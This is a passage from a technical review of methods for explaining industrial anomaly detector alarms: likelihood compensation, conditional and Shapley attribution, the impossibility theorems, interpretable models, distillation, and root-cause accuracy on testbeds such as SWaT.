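The repair that Idé and Abe propose is likelihood compensation, which Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, had introduced two years earlier. It looks for a small change to the inputs that would make the forecast agree with the meter. If δ is the list of changes, one per input, the method minimises

[y − f(x + δ)]² / 2σ² + (λ/2) Σ δᵢ² + ν Σ |δᵢ|

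The first term measures the remaining disagreement relative to σ, the usual size of the forecast's errors. The other two terms keep the changes small and few, and λ and ν set how strongly they do so. The resulting changes are the attribution.

In the example, each extra degree adds 4 kW to the forecast. If the meter reads 140 kW, changing only the temperature gives a correction of about +10°C, because 140 kW would be normal for a 40°C afternoon. If the meter reads 60 kW, the correction is about −10°C. The penalties make both corrections slightly smaller. Idé and Abe confirmed this sensitivity on an artificial problem with two test points that had identical inputs but observed values of +1 and −1. Likelihood compensation gave the two points different attributions, while every other method they tried gave both points the same one.

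The correction expresses an error in kilowatts as degrees, so it does not mean that the thermometer was wrong. The method can assign the error only to the model's inputs. If a faulty chiller is wasting electricity and no input measures the chiller, the method must still attribute the excess to the weather or the time. It also relies on the meter being roughly right. Idé and Abe say that if the error in *y* is far outside the expected range, the attribution problem is ill-posed for any method. This is a serious limitation in equipment monitoring, where a broken sensor is one of the likelier causes of an alarm.

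Their field test used a month of hourly data from an office building in India. A commercial tool, which the researchers could query but not inspect, predicted electricity use from 12 weather and calendar inputs. October 2 and October 18–20 stood out as anomalous. For the second period, likelihood compensation highlighted the time of day and the indicators for Saturday and Sunday, which suggested that a Thursday had looked like a weekend. October 2 and October 19 turned out to be national holidays, so the researchers concluded that the building was probably fine and that the tool lacked a full calendar. LIME showed little beyond the ordinary weekly pattern, and the team lacked the training data needed for Shapley values and the baseline needed for integrated gradients.

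At the start of the project, the researchers interviewed 10 professionals, who named diagnosing past anomalies as one of their top priorities. The researchers report that these professionals "highly appreciated" the result, and IBM has since included the method in a product. However, the paper gives no ratings and does not compare how well people diagnosed anomalies with and without the method. Both anomalies fell on holidays, so the case shows that the method can expose a gap in a model, but not that it can locate broken equipment.

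### Readings the equipment could not produce

Likelihood compensation, LIME, Shapley values and most counterfactual methods all change the detector's inputs, and the changed inputs may be physically impossible. For example, a pump might be off, with the flow meter beside it correctly reading zero, while a level sensor elsewhere has failed. To measure the flow meter's contribution, KernelSHAP replaces the zero with values from normal data, including typical daytime flows. The detector then scores a state in which water flows through the pipe while the pump is off. A good detector gives this state a high anomaly score, so the correct zero reading appears to have lowered the score, and the attribution partly reflects a state the plant was never in.

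Idé and colleagues note that an engineer can add a penalty to their formula to rule out infeasible inputs, but someone has to specify which inputs are infeasible. Conditional attribution instead learns this from data by taking replacement values only from comparable normal periods. When the pump is off, those periods all have zero flow, so replacing the flow reading changes nothing and the method attributes none of the anomaly to the flow meter.

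Mishra and colleagues, who developed this version in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, also derived a limit on how much the choice of replacement matters:

|φ(conditional) − φ(marginal)| ≤ L × W₁

Here φ(marginal) is the attribution when the replacements come from all normal data, and L is the steepest rate at which the score can change with that sensor. W₁, the Wasserstein distance, measures how much the sensor's normal values in the present context differ from its normal values overall. If the sensor is unrelated to the others, W₁ is zero and the two attributions agree. The limit gets looser as the relationship gets stronger. Because this is only an upper limit, a large value does not prove that the attributions differ much, nor does it show which one is right.

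Similar periods are hard to find when there are dozens of sensors, because irrelevant fluctuations dominate the comparison. Mishra and colleagues therefore compress each window of 50 time steps to a few numbers and use those to search for similar windows. One version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE) for the compression, and the other uses UMAP, a technique designed to keep similar windows close together. Both then draw on the three nearest normal windows.

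They tested the method on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with 51 sensors, and on MSDS, a set of 10 measurements from a computing cluster. Researchers had attacked SWaT and injected faults into the cluster, so the affected signals were known. The table shows top-three recall, the average share of the affected signals that a method ranked among its first three. ShaTS is a version of Shapley values for time series.

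| Method | SWaT | MSDS |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.059 | 0.300 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.311 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.915 |
| Conditional attribution, VAE | 0.537 | 0.948 |
| Conditional attribution, UMAP | 0.481 | 0.956 |

The random figures are 3 divided by the number of signals. KernelSHAP did no better than chance on either dataset. ShaTS did far better, so the failure does not extend to every use of Shapley values. Conditional attribution beat ShaTS clearly on SWaT and slightly on MSDS. On SWaT, it beat ShaTS with all five types of detector tested.

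Even so, 0.537 leaves many failures. In 14 of 36 attacks on SWaT, the VAE version put none of the attacked signals in its top three. Part of the problem may be that when an attack disturbs several sensors, the software must look for normal periods that resemble a partly abnormal plant, and even the closest matches may not be very similar. Replacing a sensor's reading with a value from one of those periods can still produce an impossible combination. The results also depend on the method's window length, with top-three recall for the VAE version falling from 0.592 with windows of 5 time steps to 0.287 with windows of 500.

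The blast-furnace test at Paul Wurth used about two million observations from more than 100 sensors. Mishra and colleagues compared the attributions with anomalies that experts had annotated, and inserted artificial faults such as spikes, slow drifts and signals that dropped to zero. Process engineers confirmed that the method identified the correct groups of sensors "in nearly all evaluated anomalies". The researchers do not report how many anomalies were evaluated or whether the engineers saw another method's answers, so this result is encouraging but much weaker evidence than the results in the table.

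### The choice of background data

SHAP takes its replacement values from a set of readings called the background data. Software often selects these readings at random, and a different selection can change the explanation. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger tried to reduce this dependence by choosing, for each anomaly, the 100 training readings most similar to it, giving more weight to the inputs that matter most to consumption. They compared this method with random selection on data from a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office, using ten forecasting models and five explanation methods.

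The choice of background data changed the explanation of the home anomaly mentioned earlier. The most prominent inputs were dates and times, such as the month, when the background data was random, but earlier energy use and the weather when it was similar. The model, forecast and reading were identical in both cases, so a software setting alone might have changed what an operator investigated.

Across the 25 combinations of dataset and explanation method, the researchers report that similar background data reduced the variability of the explanations by about 38% on average. The reductions ranged from 4% to 80%, and 10 of the 25 were not statistically significant. "Variability" here means how much an input's attribution differs from one anomaly to another, not whether the software gives the same answer when run twice on the same anomaly. Different anomalies may have different causes, in which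 case their explanations should differ.

Such a reduction can also occur because the attributions themselves are smaller. SHAP values add up to the forecast minus the average forecast for the background data. If the background readings resemble the anomalous one, their forecasts will tend to be similar too, leaving less to divide among the inputs, so both the attributions and the spread between them shrink. Idé and Abe describe the extreme case, in which all the comparison readings lie so close to the flagged one that the difference vanishes and the attribution becomes meaningless. Some of the 38% reduction may reflect better comparisons and some may be shrinkage. The study did not compare its explanations with known causes, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

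Idé and Abe ran a more direct test of stability on house prices in Boston. They recalculated the explanation for one anomalous price ten times, each time with a different random sample of 100 background records. For the number of rooms, the standard deviation of the Shapley value was larger than the value itself. Doubling the sample size did not change this. With that much variation, a single run can't show whether the number of rooms mattered.

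### When methods disagree

An operator might try to resolve such doubts by running several methods and trusting the inputs they all select. Idé and Abe tested agreement between methods on the five most anomalous cases in each of three datasets, two of house prices and one of diabetes patients. They compared the top quarter of inputs selected by Shapley values and by LIME with the top quarter selected by likelihood compensation. The average overlap was 67% to 80% for Shapley values and 80% to 100% for LIME. The methods therefore mostly selected the same inputs, but each dataset has only 9 to 13 inputs, so the top quarter is just two or three of them.

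On the Californian house prices, LIME and likelihood compensation picked the same top inputs every time, but across all inputs their signs matched only 48% of the time. Much of this mismatch arises because the signs mean different things. A positive LIME coefficient means that raising the input would raise the forecast, while a positive correction from likelihood compensation means that a higher input would fit the observed value better. When the observed value is below the forecast, the two signs should be opposite, which a reader who didn't know this would see as a contradiction.

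Explanation methods can also agree because their arithmetic is similar, as it was for the squared Mahalanobis distance. Idé and Abe prove more generally that Shapley values and integrated gradients, averaged over the same background data, are equal up to second-order terms (those that capture slopes and simple curvature).

A proper test of explanations needs cases with a known answer. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, therefore chose two datasets: photographs of wire mesh in which people had marked the defects, and simulated company accounts in which auditing experts had identified the signs of fraud. They also chose accurate detectors, so that a detector's mistakes would not count against the explanations. For the accounts, however, they passed over the best-performing detector, a one-class support vector machine, because their earlier work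 had found its decisions erratic.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a stable attribution may not support the conclusion people draw from it. An operator who sees a large positive number beside a valve may assume that closing the valve slightly would lower the anomaly score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a broad class of methods and models, this inference can be no better than a guess.

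The theorems apply to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model's output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a detector has only one sensor, which measures a valve's position. Its score is 0 at the baseline position of 0 and 11 at the current position of 2, so by completeness the valve's attribution must be 11. Two different detectors could fit this description. In the first, the score rises steadily between the two positions. In the second, it peaks at 12 when the valve is at 1.8 and then falls. Closing the valve slightly would lower the score in the first detector and raise it in the second. Since both give an attribution of 11, no rule that uses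 only the attribution can determine which of these would happen.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this always happens under two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of variation that the user is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way within that range and are made of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

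Then, for any local behaviour and any number, some model in the family has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. It follows that any rule for telling two behaviours apart from the attribution must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case success rates on models with each of the two behaviours. A rule that recognises rising scores at least 70% of the time, whatever the model, can be sure of recognising falling ones no more than 30% of the time. A weighted coin does equally well.

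This rules out a general guarantee, but not the methods themselves. The attribution still correctly divides the difference from the baseline. It may also be informative about a particular detector if the data or the training excludes the awkward models, but the user would need a reason to believe that. Plain slopes are not complete, and the same paper proves that they reliably show whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. Conditional attribution is not complete either when there are several sensors, but it still has the problem. With one sensor, it also subtracts an average score at other readings, so the valve example applies unchanged.

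Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Slopes and LIME could do better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. These were ordinary prediction models, so the size of the effect for anomaly detectors on industrial equipment is uncertain.

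A zero attribution can mislead in the same way. In the two-sensor heating unit, the temperature had an attribution of zero, even though a small change in that reading would have altered the score considerably.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether closing a valve would lower the score, the software can score copies of the reading with the valve at 20 nearby positions. Doing this for every sensor in a VAV unit with 12 readings takes 240 evaluations, compared with 4,096 for exact Shapley values. The results show only how the detector responds, and large changes to a single sensor can again produce impossible readings.

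*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues, without disputing these theorems, that the situation is worse. The theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues require a rich family of models, while *Sum-of-Parts* proves a different impossibility result for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It also criticizes the earlier work for offering no clear way forward, which is a little unfair given the advice to query the model. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead of single ones, and proves a positive result for these attributions. For the heating unit, such an attribution could assign the whole anomaly to the valve and the temperature as a pair, but the technician would still have to find out which of the two was wrong.

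## Do explanations get worse as detectors grow more complex, and would a simpler detector avoid the problem?

The evidence is mixed on whether anomaly detectors follow the trade-off described in many introductions to machine learning, in which models become harder to interpret as they become more complex and more accurate. Some kinds of complexity make attributions less informative or increase the computation they require, but others hardly matter, and in some experiments the more complex detector had better explanations. A simple detector may be easy to explain only because it ignores the relationships between sensors that a fault disturbs.

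### Kinds of complexity

Adding inputs does little by itself to make explanations worse. Suppose a detector multiplies each of 20 sensor readings by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Each sensor's attribution is its weight times the difference between its reading and the baseline reading, and the 20 attributions add up to exactly the difference between the device's score and the baseline score. With 171 sensors, the list is tedious to read but still exact.

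Interactions are more of a problem. Two sensors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other, as with the valve and the air temperature in the heating unit. Twenty sensors form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an attribution with 20 entries cannot display them all. Suppose a detector has four sensors, A to D, and its score comes only from mismatches. A mismatch between A and B adds 6 points, and so does one between C and D. Shapley values split each mismatch evenly, so every sensor gets 3 points. If the 6-point mismatches were instead between A and C and between B and D, every sensor would still get 3 points. The attribution is the same in both cases, so a technician could not use it to find out which sensors disagree.

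Curvature matters mainly to linear fits such as LIME's, which leave out second-order terms. These terms grow with the square of the distance from the flagged reading. For the heating unit's Mahalanobis score, changing the temperature by *h* produces an error of

h² / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two sensors. With a correlation of 0.8, the error is 0.07 points for a change of 0.16 and 7.1 points for a change of 1.6. If the correlation were 0.95, the second error would be 26 points. The detector would still be a one-line formula with two inputs, so a detector doesn't need to be large to be badly approximated.

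Time windows multiply the number of inputs, so a window of 50 time steps from 51 sensors contains 2,550 values. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* defines an attribution for each value, then sums each sensor's attributions into one number. The sum is easier to read, but contributions of +4 early in the window and −4 later would cancel, and the sensor would appear irrelevant. The method's accuracy drops with longer windows, which is at least consistent with long windows being harder to explain.

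Neural networks also compute with internal features that no sensor measures. They may store more features than they have internal dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating overlapping features, to examine Chronos, a large forecasting model pretrained on many time series. The early layers contained features for simple frequencies, the middle layers had features for detecting changes that strongly affected the forecasts, and the last layers held more abstract summaries. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) found no sign of superposition in a small model trained for a single forecasting task, so larger pretrained models may be harder to interpret. However, *Superposition Is Not Necessary* also cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can extract sensible-looking features even from untrained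 networks with random weights, so finding such features is weak evidence that anyone has understood the model.

### The cost of exact Shapley values

An exact Shapley calculation must score about a million groups of sensors when there are 20 sensors, and about 10¹⁵ when there are 50. A computer that can run the detector a million times a second would need about one second for 20 sensors and 36 years for 50. Averaging each group's score over 100 background readings would make both calculations take 100 times as long.

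These figures assume that the software knows nothing about the detector's structure. If the score is a sum of separate effects, one per sensor, switching a sensor changes the score by the same amount in any order, so one switch per sensor is enough. If the sensors interact only in pairs, the Shapley value is still easy to compute:

φᵢ = ½ × (change when sensor i switches first + change when it switches last)

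The score change from switching a sensor first includes none of its pair effects, and the change from switching it last includes all of them. The average of the two includes half of each pair effect, which is that sensor's fair share. For the heating unit at the reading (2, 1), switching the valve first adds 11.1 points and switching it last adds 2.2. The average is 6.7, which matches the full calculation. With 20 sensors, this shortcut needs 42 scores instead of a million, and with 50 sensors it needs 102.

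The shortcut fails once three or more sensors interact. The computation needed for an exact answer therefore depends heavily on how many sensors interact at once, and a detector with 50 inputs can take less computation to explain than one with 20. Neural networks are not guaranteed to have only pairwise interactions, so the shortcut is not safe to use on them. Conditional attribution does not use groups of sensors at all. With three replacements per sensor, it runs the detector only 153 more times for 51 sensors.

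### What a short explanation must get wrong

A faster computer would solve the cost problem but not another one, which is that a much simpler account of a model cannot match it everywhere. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves this using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function *f*, written K(f), is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function *g* that imitates *f*, and shows that if

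K(g) < K(f) − c

for a small constant *c*, then *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input. The proof takes only a few lines. If the two functions agreed on every input, the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. Then K(f) could not be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is sound, but it guarantees only one disagreement between the surrogate and the detector, which might occur on a combination of readings that the equipment never produces. It applies to surrogates that imitate the whole detector, such as a set of rules. It doesn't directly apply to an attribution for a single alarm, because an attribution isn't meant to reproduce the detector's other outputs. The theorem also measures complexity by the length of the shortest possible program, not the size of the software, so a network with a million weights could count as simple if a two-line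 rule reproduced its output exactly.

Rao also calculates how long an explanation might have to be. If the score changes gradually, one can divide each sensor's range into bands and record one score for each combination of bands. With ten bands per sensor, two sensors need 100 entries and 12 sensors need a trillion. A table that large would be sufficient but isn't always necessary, since a linear detector with 12 sensors needs only 12 weights and a constant.

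Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the calculation. They show that, apart from small terms,

prediction loss + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the task

Prediction loss is the average logarithm of the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct output. Task complexity is the average length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. The explanation must be completely faithful, meaning someone could use it to compute the model's output to any desired accuracy.

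The inequality makes sense if we treat the explanation as a compressed copy of the model. That copy, plus corrections for the model's mistakes, is enough to reconstruct the correct output, so the two together cannot be shorter than the shortest program that produces that output. If a task has a complexity of 8 million bits and the model's loss is 1 million bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 7 million bits, about the length of a long novel.

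Suzuki and Wang conclude that in complex settings people should stop expecting complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. This is reasonable for chatbots and image generators, their main examples, but less convincing for anomaly detectors. The correct verdict on a single reading is either "alarm" or "no alarm", and a program of a few bits can print either one. The right-hand side of the inequality is therefore close to zero, so the inequality sets no useful minimum length. It could still matter for a model that must forecast thousands of sensor values at once.

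These results do not show that explanations get steadily worse as models grow. A detector could double in size without becoming more complex in Rao's sense, and even if it did, an explanation of one alarm might be as good as before.

### Measurements across models

Mishra and colleagues compared detectors directly in their tests of conditional attribution on SWaT, the water-treatment testbed. They applied the same four explanation methods to five neural networks: a VAE, a plain autoencoder, an LSTM (which carries a memory from one time step to the next), a temporal convolutional network (TCN, which scans the series with filters), and a transformer. The table shows the share of attacked sensors that each method ranked in its top three. The F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that were real) and recall (the share of anomalies detected).

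| Detector | F1 | KernelSHAP | ShaTS | Conditional, VAE | Conditional, UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.926 | 0.055 | 0.393 | 0.537 | 0.481 |
| Autoencoder | 0.934 | 0.097 | 0.332 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| LSTM | 0.948 | 0.041 | 0.407 | 0.490 | 0.462 |
| TCN | 0.975 | 0.046 | 0.462 | 0.555 | 0.569 |
| Transformer | 0.959 | 0.092 | 0.475 | 0.564 | 0.518 |

With three of the four methods, the transformer's explanations found more of the attacked sensors than the plain autoencoder's. The fourth, KernelSHAP, was close to chance for every detector. With the other three methods, the two most accurate detectors also had the best explanations. This is the reverse of the usual claim. Plausibly, an explanation method has a better score to work with when the detector responds more strongly to the attack and less to background noise.

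The table measures whether explanations were correct, though, not whether they were faithful. A better detector could raise every number in a column even if the explanation method described the detector no more accurately. All five detectors are neural networks, so the table cannot show how they would compare with a much simpler model.

Image recognition models cover a wider range of sizes. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger models have better explanations. They compared 11 models with 7 million to 303 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), using five explanation methods and three sets of pictures in which people had outlined the relevant region. One of their measures takes the pixels that the explanation ranks highest, as many as the outline contains, and calculates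 the share that falls inside the outline. In most comparisons, the larger models' explanations were no better.

They did not find a steady decline either. On photographs of pets, integrated gradients scored 0.347 for a model with 11 million parameters and 0.328 for one with 303 million. The outlines cover about 30% of each picture on average, so random pixels would score about 0.30, not much less than either model. On chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, the scores were close to zero even for models that classified the images fairly well. Those models may have relied on something outside the outlined region, in which case a faithful explanation should score badly.

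Other results conflict. *Language Model as Visual Explainer* (2024) reports that explanation scores rose as ResNet image networks got deeper. But in its figures for a small image dataset, the deepest of three networks from another family, VGG, scored slightly below the other two. Results also conflict for language models that explain their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in size, while *Lie to Me* (2026) found no strong link between size and faithfulness in 12 reasoning models.

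There is less evidence on the newest time-series models. *TimeSAE* (2026) tested its own explanation method on two recent foundation models, Chronos 2 and Toto, and the method scored better than an earlier one, TimeX++, on every measure. This suggests that the choice of explanation method still matters for large models, but it does not show whether a smaller model would have been easier to explain, because both methods explained the same models.

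### When the simpler detector is the worse one

The simplest kind of detector scores each sensor separately and adds up the results. For the heating unit, its score would be v² + t², with no term for the relationship between the valve and the temperature. The explanation is very clear because each sensor's attribution is its own squared value.

This detector would miss the stuck temperature sensor. At the reading (2, 0), its score is 4, well below the alarm threshold of 9.21. If the valve opened further, to 3.2, the score would reach 10.2 and set off the alarm, but the explanation would attribute 100% of the score to the valve, because a sensor stuck at its average value adds nothing. That explanation would accurately reflect how the detector computed the score, but it would always identify the wrong component. A more complex detector that has learned how valve position relates to temperature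 might detect the mismatch.

Some simple detectors analyse sensors together, and some perform very well. Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) compared 18 detectors in *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, using data from a storage system made by Scality. They ran the system for 18 hours at a time, recorded 171 measurements every minute, and introduced faults by disconnecting disks, disrupting servers' network connections or killing software processes. This produced 215 time series, 83 of them without faults.

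The best neural networks trained on the fault-free series. KMAD, a clustering method without this training, performed about as well as they did, with no statistically significant difference. The networks were better at detecting subtle faults, such as the loss of one disk, while KMAD was better when a server failure disturbed most of the system at once. A company mainly concerned about subtle faults would therefore be worse off with KMAD.

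Choosing KMAD would not have solved the diagnosis problem either. Stanzione and colleagues ranked the 171 measurements by the score each one received from KMAD and from two neural networks, and all three rankings were almost indistinguishable from random order. The rankings looked best when several software processes failed together, but those failures affected about 140 measurements on average, compared with about four for a single disk failure. A measurement picked at random would therefore be among those affected by the software failures about 82% of the time.

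The test did not use separate explanation methods such as Shapley values, which might have produced better attributions. Still, it is evidence against the idea that replacing a neural network with an older technique will automatically make alarms easier to diagnose. Older techniques can also be hard to interpret. For example, Li and colleagues list Isolation Forest, introduced in 2008, among the detectors that need a separate explanation method. A single tree is readable, but the detector's score averages over many random trees.

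Simple models are competitive on some building data too. *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?* (2025) found that Chronos did worse than statistical models at classifying readings in large datasets. That task is not anomaly detection, but this finding and the small autoencoder's better results than MOMENT on simulated jet engines suggest that engineers should test a small model before paying for a large one.

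### The case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument against explaining complex models after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that people should build models they can read from the start. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly, she says, would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. Rao's theorem supports the first half of this argument.

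Rudin also disputes the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. She reports that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as a person's age. Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. A short list of rules that used only age, sex and the number of prior offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts. She argues more generally that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

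An interpretable model can express things that an attribution cannot. For the heating unit, an engineer might write one rule that raises an alarm if the air is at least 1.5 units colder than the valve position predicts. It would catch the reading (2, 0), where the air is 1.6 units colder than predicted. If readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, only about 0.6% of normal ones would trigger it. The rule describes the mismatch directly instead of assigning part of the anomaly to each sensor.

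There are good objections to applying Rudin's argument to anomaly detection. Her evidence comes mostly from models trained on known outcomes, which let researchers check whether a simple model is as accurate as a complex one. Operators of industrial equipment rarely have many labelled faults, so they may find out what a simple detector misses only after something breaks. In the Scality tests, deliberately created faults revealed differences that would probably not have appeared in an ordinary week of operation.

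Someone also has to choose the meaningful inputs. The rule for the heating unit works because an engineer knew that the valve affects the temperature. With 20 sensors there are 190 pairs to consider, before allowing for delays between one sensor and another. Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build. This seems worthwhile for a plant with a few well-understood machines, but less obviously so for a company with thousands of different devices.

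Readable models can also become unreadable as they grow. A decision tree five questions deep has at most 32 endpoints, while one 15 questions deep may have more than 32,000. A linear formula with 171 weights is fully visible, but few operators could use it to predict what the detector will do next.

### Distillation and surrogate rules

Distillation is an attempt to get the benefits of both kinds of model. A complex "teacher" model labels a large amount of data, and a simpler "student" learns to reproduce the labels. For a 2026 smart-meter system, developers trained two types of decision-tree ensemble on a year of hourly electricity data from 200 buildings, then used them to label readings that nobody had checked. The student, an Explainable Boosting Machine, was trained on those labels. It adds up one curve for each input, sometimes with extra terms for selected pairs, so an engineer can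 see from the curve for outdoor temperature or time of day exactly how that input affects the score. The developers report that the student matched the teacher's performance.

The student replaces the teacher in the running system, whereas a surrogate only explains the teacher's alarms. Because the student raises the alarms itself, its curves explain them faithfully. Rao's theorem still implies that a much simpler student will disagree with its teacher somewhere. This disagreement may change which faults the system detects, but it no longer makes the explanation unfaithful.

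Distillation also passes on the teacher's mistakes. If the ensemble labels every public holiday as an anomaly, the student will learn to do the same, and a high rate of agreement between them will not reveal the problem. An engineer might spot it in the readable curves by noticing that the score jumps on days when the building is closed.

A surrogate leaves the complex detector in place. Helali Moghadam, Rzymowski and Kulas (2024), in *Enabling Smart Retrofitting and Performance Anomaly Detection for a Sensorized Vessel*, tried a surrogate on the *Tucana*, a ship that sails between Gdansk and Gdynia in Poland. They trained two detectors on three months of data from eight signals, including engine speed, battery voltage, rudder angle and heading. A plain autoencoder evaluated each ten-second average separately, while an LSTM autoencoder processed two minutes of data at a time.

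They explained each detector by training a random forest on its output to find the most influential signals, then training a small decision tree on those signals and turning its branches into if-then rules. They tested the system on a period with a propeller failure and another with deliberately difficult manoeuvres. A domain expert who reviewed the results judged that the LSTM autoencoder had precision above 80% and recall above 90%, and that the plain autoencoder performed much worse.

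The expert also found the more complex detector's rules more logical. Those rules relied mostly on movement, such as rudder angle and speed, while the plain autoencoder's rules often relied on battery voltage, which the expert considered irrelevant to an abnormal manoeuvre. The more complex detector again had the better explanation, although the evidence is one expert's opinion about one ship. The battery voltage rules may also have been useful, because if they described the plain autoencoder accurately, they showed the expert that it was reacting to an irrelevant measurement.

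The preferred rules also have problems. One applies only when the ship's speed is between 0.06 and 0.07 metres per second, a suspiciously narrow range. Another requires a heading between 0.48 and 1.11 radians, roughly northeast, which probably reflects where the ship was going during the test and not anything about its propeller. The rules also contain no conditions on the order of events, even though the LSTM autoencoder differs from the plain one because it can read a sequence. A decision tree that takes only one moment at a time as input cannot express a condition such as "the engine sped up but the ship did not".

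Helali Moghadam and colleagues relied on the expert's judgement of the rules and did not report how often the trees agreed with the detectors. A high agreement rate can be misleading when anomalies are rare. If a detector flags 5% of readings, a tree that never flags anything agrees with it 95% of the time. It would be more useful to count how many of the detector's alarms the rules reproduce, and how often the rules flag a reading that the detector does not.

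### What a readable model still leaves out

A company could avoid these problems by using a short rule list as the detector itself. An operator could then see exactly which conditions triggered the alarm, but not necessarily why they occurred. For the VAV unit with cool supply water, a rule might raise an alarm whenever the heating valve is more than 90% open at midday. The explanation would be complete and easy to read, but it would still send the technician to a working valve. The rule could include the water temperature only if the unit had a sensor for it.

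The weights in a linear model can also mislead. Suppose two thermometers in the same duct always show the same temperature during training. A model could put all its weight on the first, all on the second, or half on each, and make the same forecasts. A minor software setting might determine which it does. If the air later became too hot, the attribution could point to either thermometer or both, even though anyone could read the whole formula.

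A rule's threshold raises a similar difficulty. The heating unit's limit of 1.5 units is a compromise between missed faults and false alarms, so the equipment does not suddenly break at 1.6. When the rule triggers an alarm, the operator must still work out whether the cause is a stuck temperature sensor, a faulty valve or cold water.

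## How often do explanations name the right component?

Published success rates range from 8% to 96%. Some of this variation comes from the detectors and explanation methods, but much of it comes from how researchers define success and when they compute the explanation.

### Ways of scoring an explanation

Some researchers test explanations by falsifying a sensor's reading or forcing a valve open, then checking how high the explanation ranks that component. These tests have a clear right answer, and researchers can repeat them across a whole plant. They are easier than many real diagnoses, though, because the manipulated component almost always has its own entry in the attribution, while a real fault may be in a part that has no sensor.

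Other researchers ask technicians which readings were relevant to a fault. This method covers real breakdowns but depends on the technicians' judgement, which should be independent of the explanation being tested. In a case study in *Causal Disentanglement Learning for Accurate Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025), domain experts looked at the model's root-cause scores before naming the causes of four anomalies. They chose the model's top-ranked variable for three of them and a different variable for the fourth. This agreement is weak evidence that the model was right, because the scores may have influenced the experts.

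If nobody knows the cause, researchers can still test whether the explanation is faithful to the detector. For example, they can replace the readings it highlights with normal ones and measure how far the anomaly score falls. A large fall shows that those readings contributed to the score, but not that anything was wrong with the corresponding components.

### 156 deliberate manipulations

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, tested explanations on 156 manipulations of industrial control systems (ICS). Of these, 43 came from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, and 24 from WADI, a related water-distribution testbed. The researchers created the other 89 in a simulated chemical plant. Each manipulation temporarily replaced the value of a sensor or an actuator (a part that acts on the process, such as a valve or pump) with a false one. The rest of the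 plant then responded, so other readings changed too. When an attack changed several components at once, the researchers counted each change separately.

The study used five detectors. Two are statistical and model each component separately. An autoregressive model (AR) predicts each reading from the previous ten, and PASAD measures how far a signal has departed from its normal pattern. The other three are neural networks that predict the whole plant's next state from the previous 50 time steps: a convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM, and a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

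The simplest explanation ranks the components by their own anomaly scores, which for every detector except PASAD are prediction errors. The table shows how this ranking performed when each detector first raised an alarm.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
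| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

With a neural network, the manipulated component had the largest error in 24% to 39% of cases. An operator who checked the ten components with the largest errors would have found it in 66% to 72% of cases. The statistical detectors did much worse, probably because they ignore the relationships between components. When the plant reacts to a false reading, the components that react can look as abnormal as the manipulated one.

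These percentages leave out the manipulations that a detector missed. The CNN detected 103 of the 156 manipulations and ranked the manipulated component first in 40 of those 103, which is only 26% of all 156. The figure for the GRU and the LSTM is 17%.
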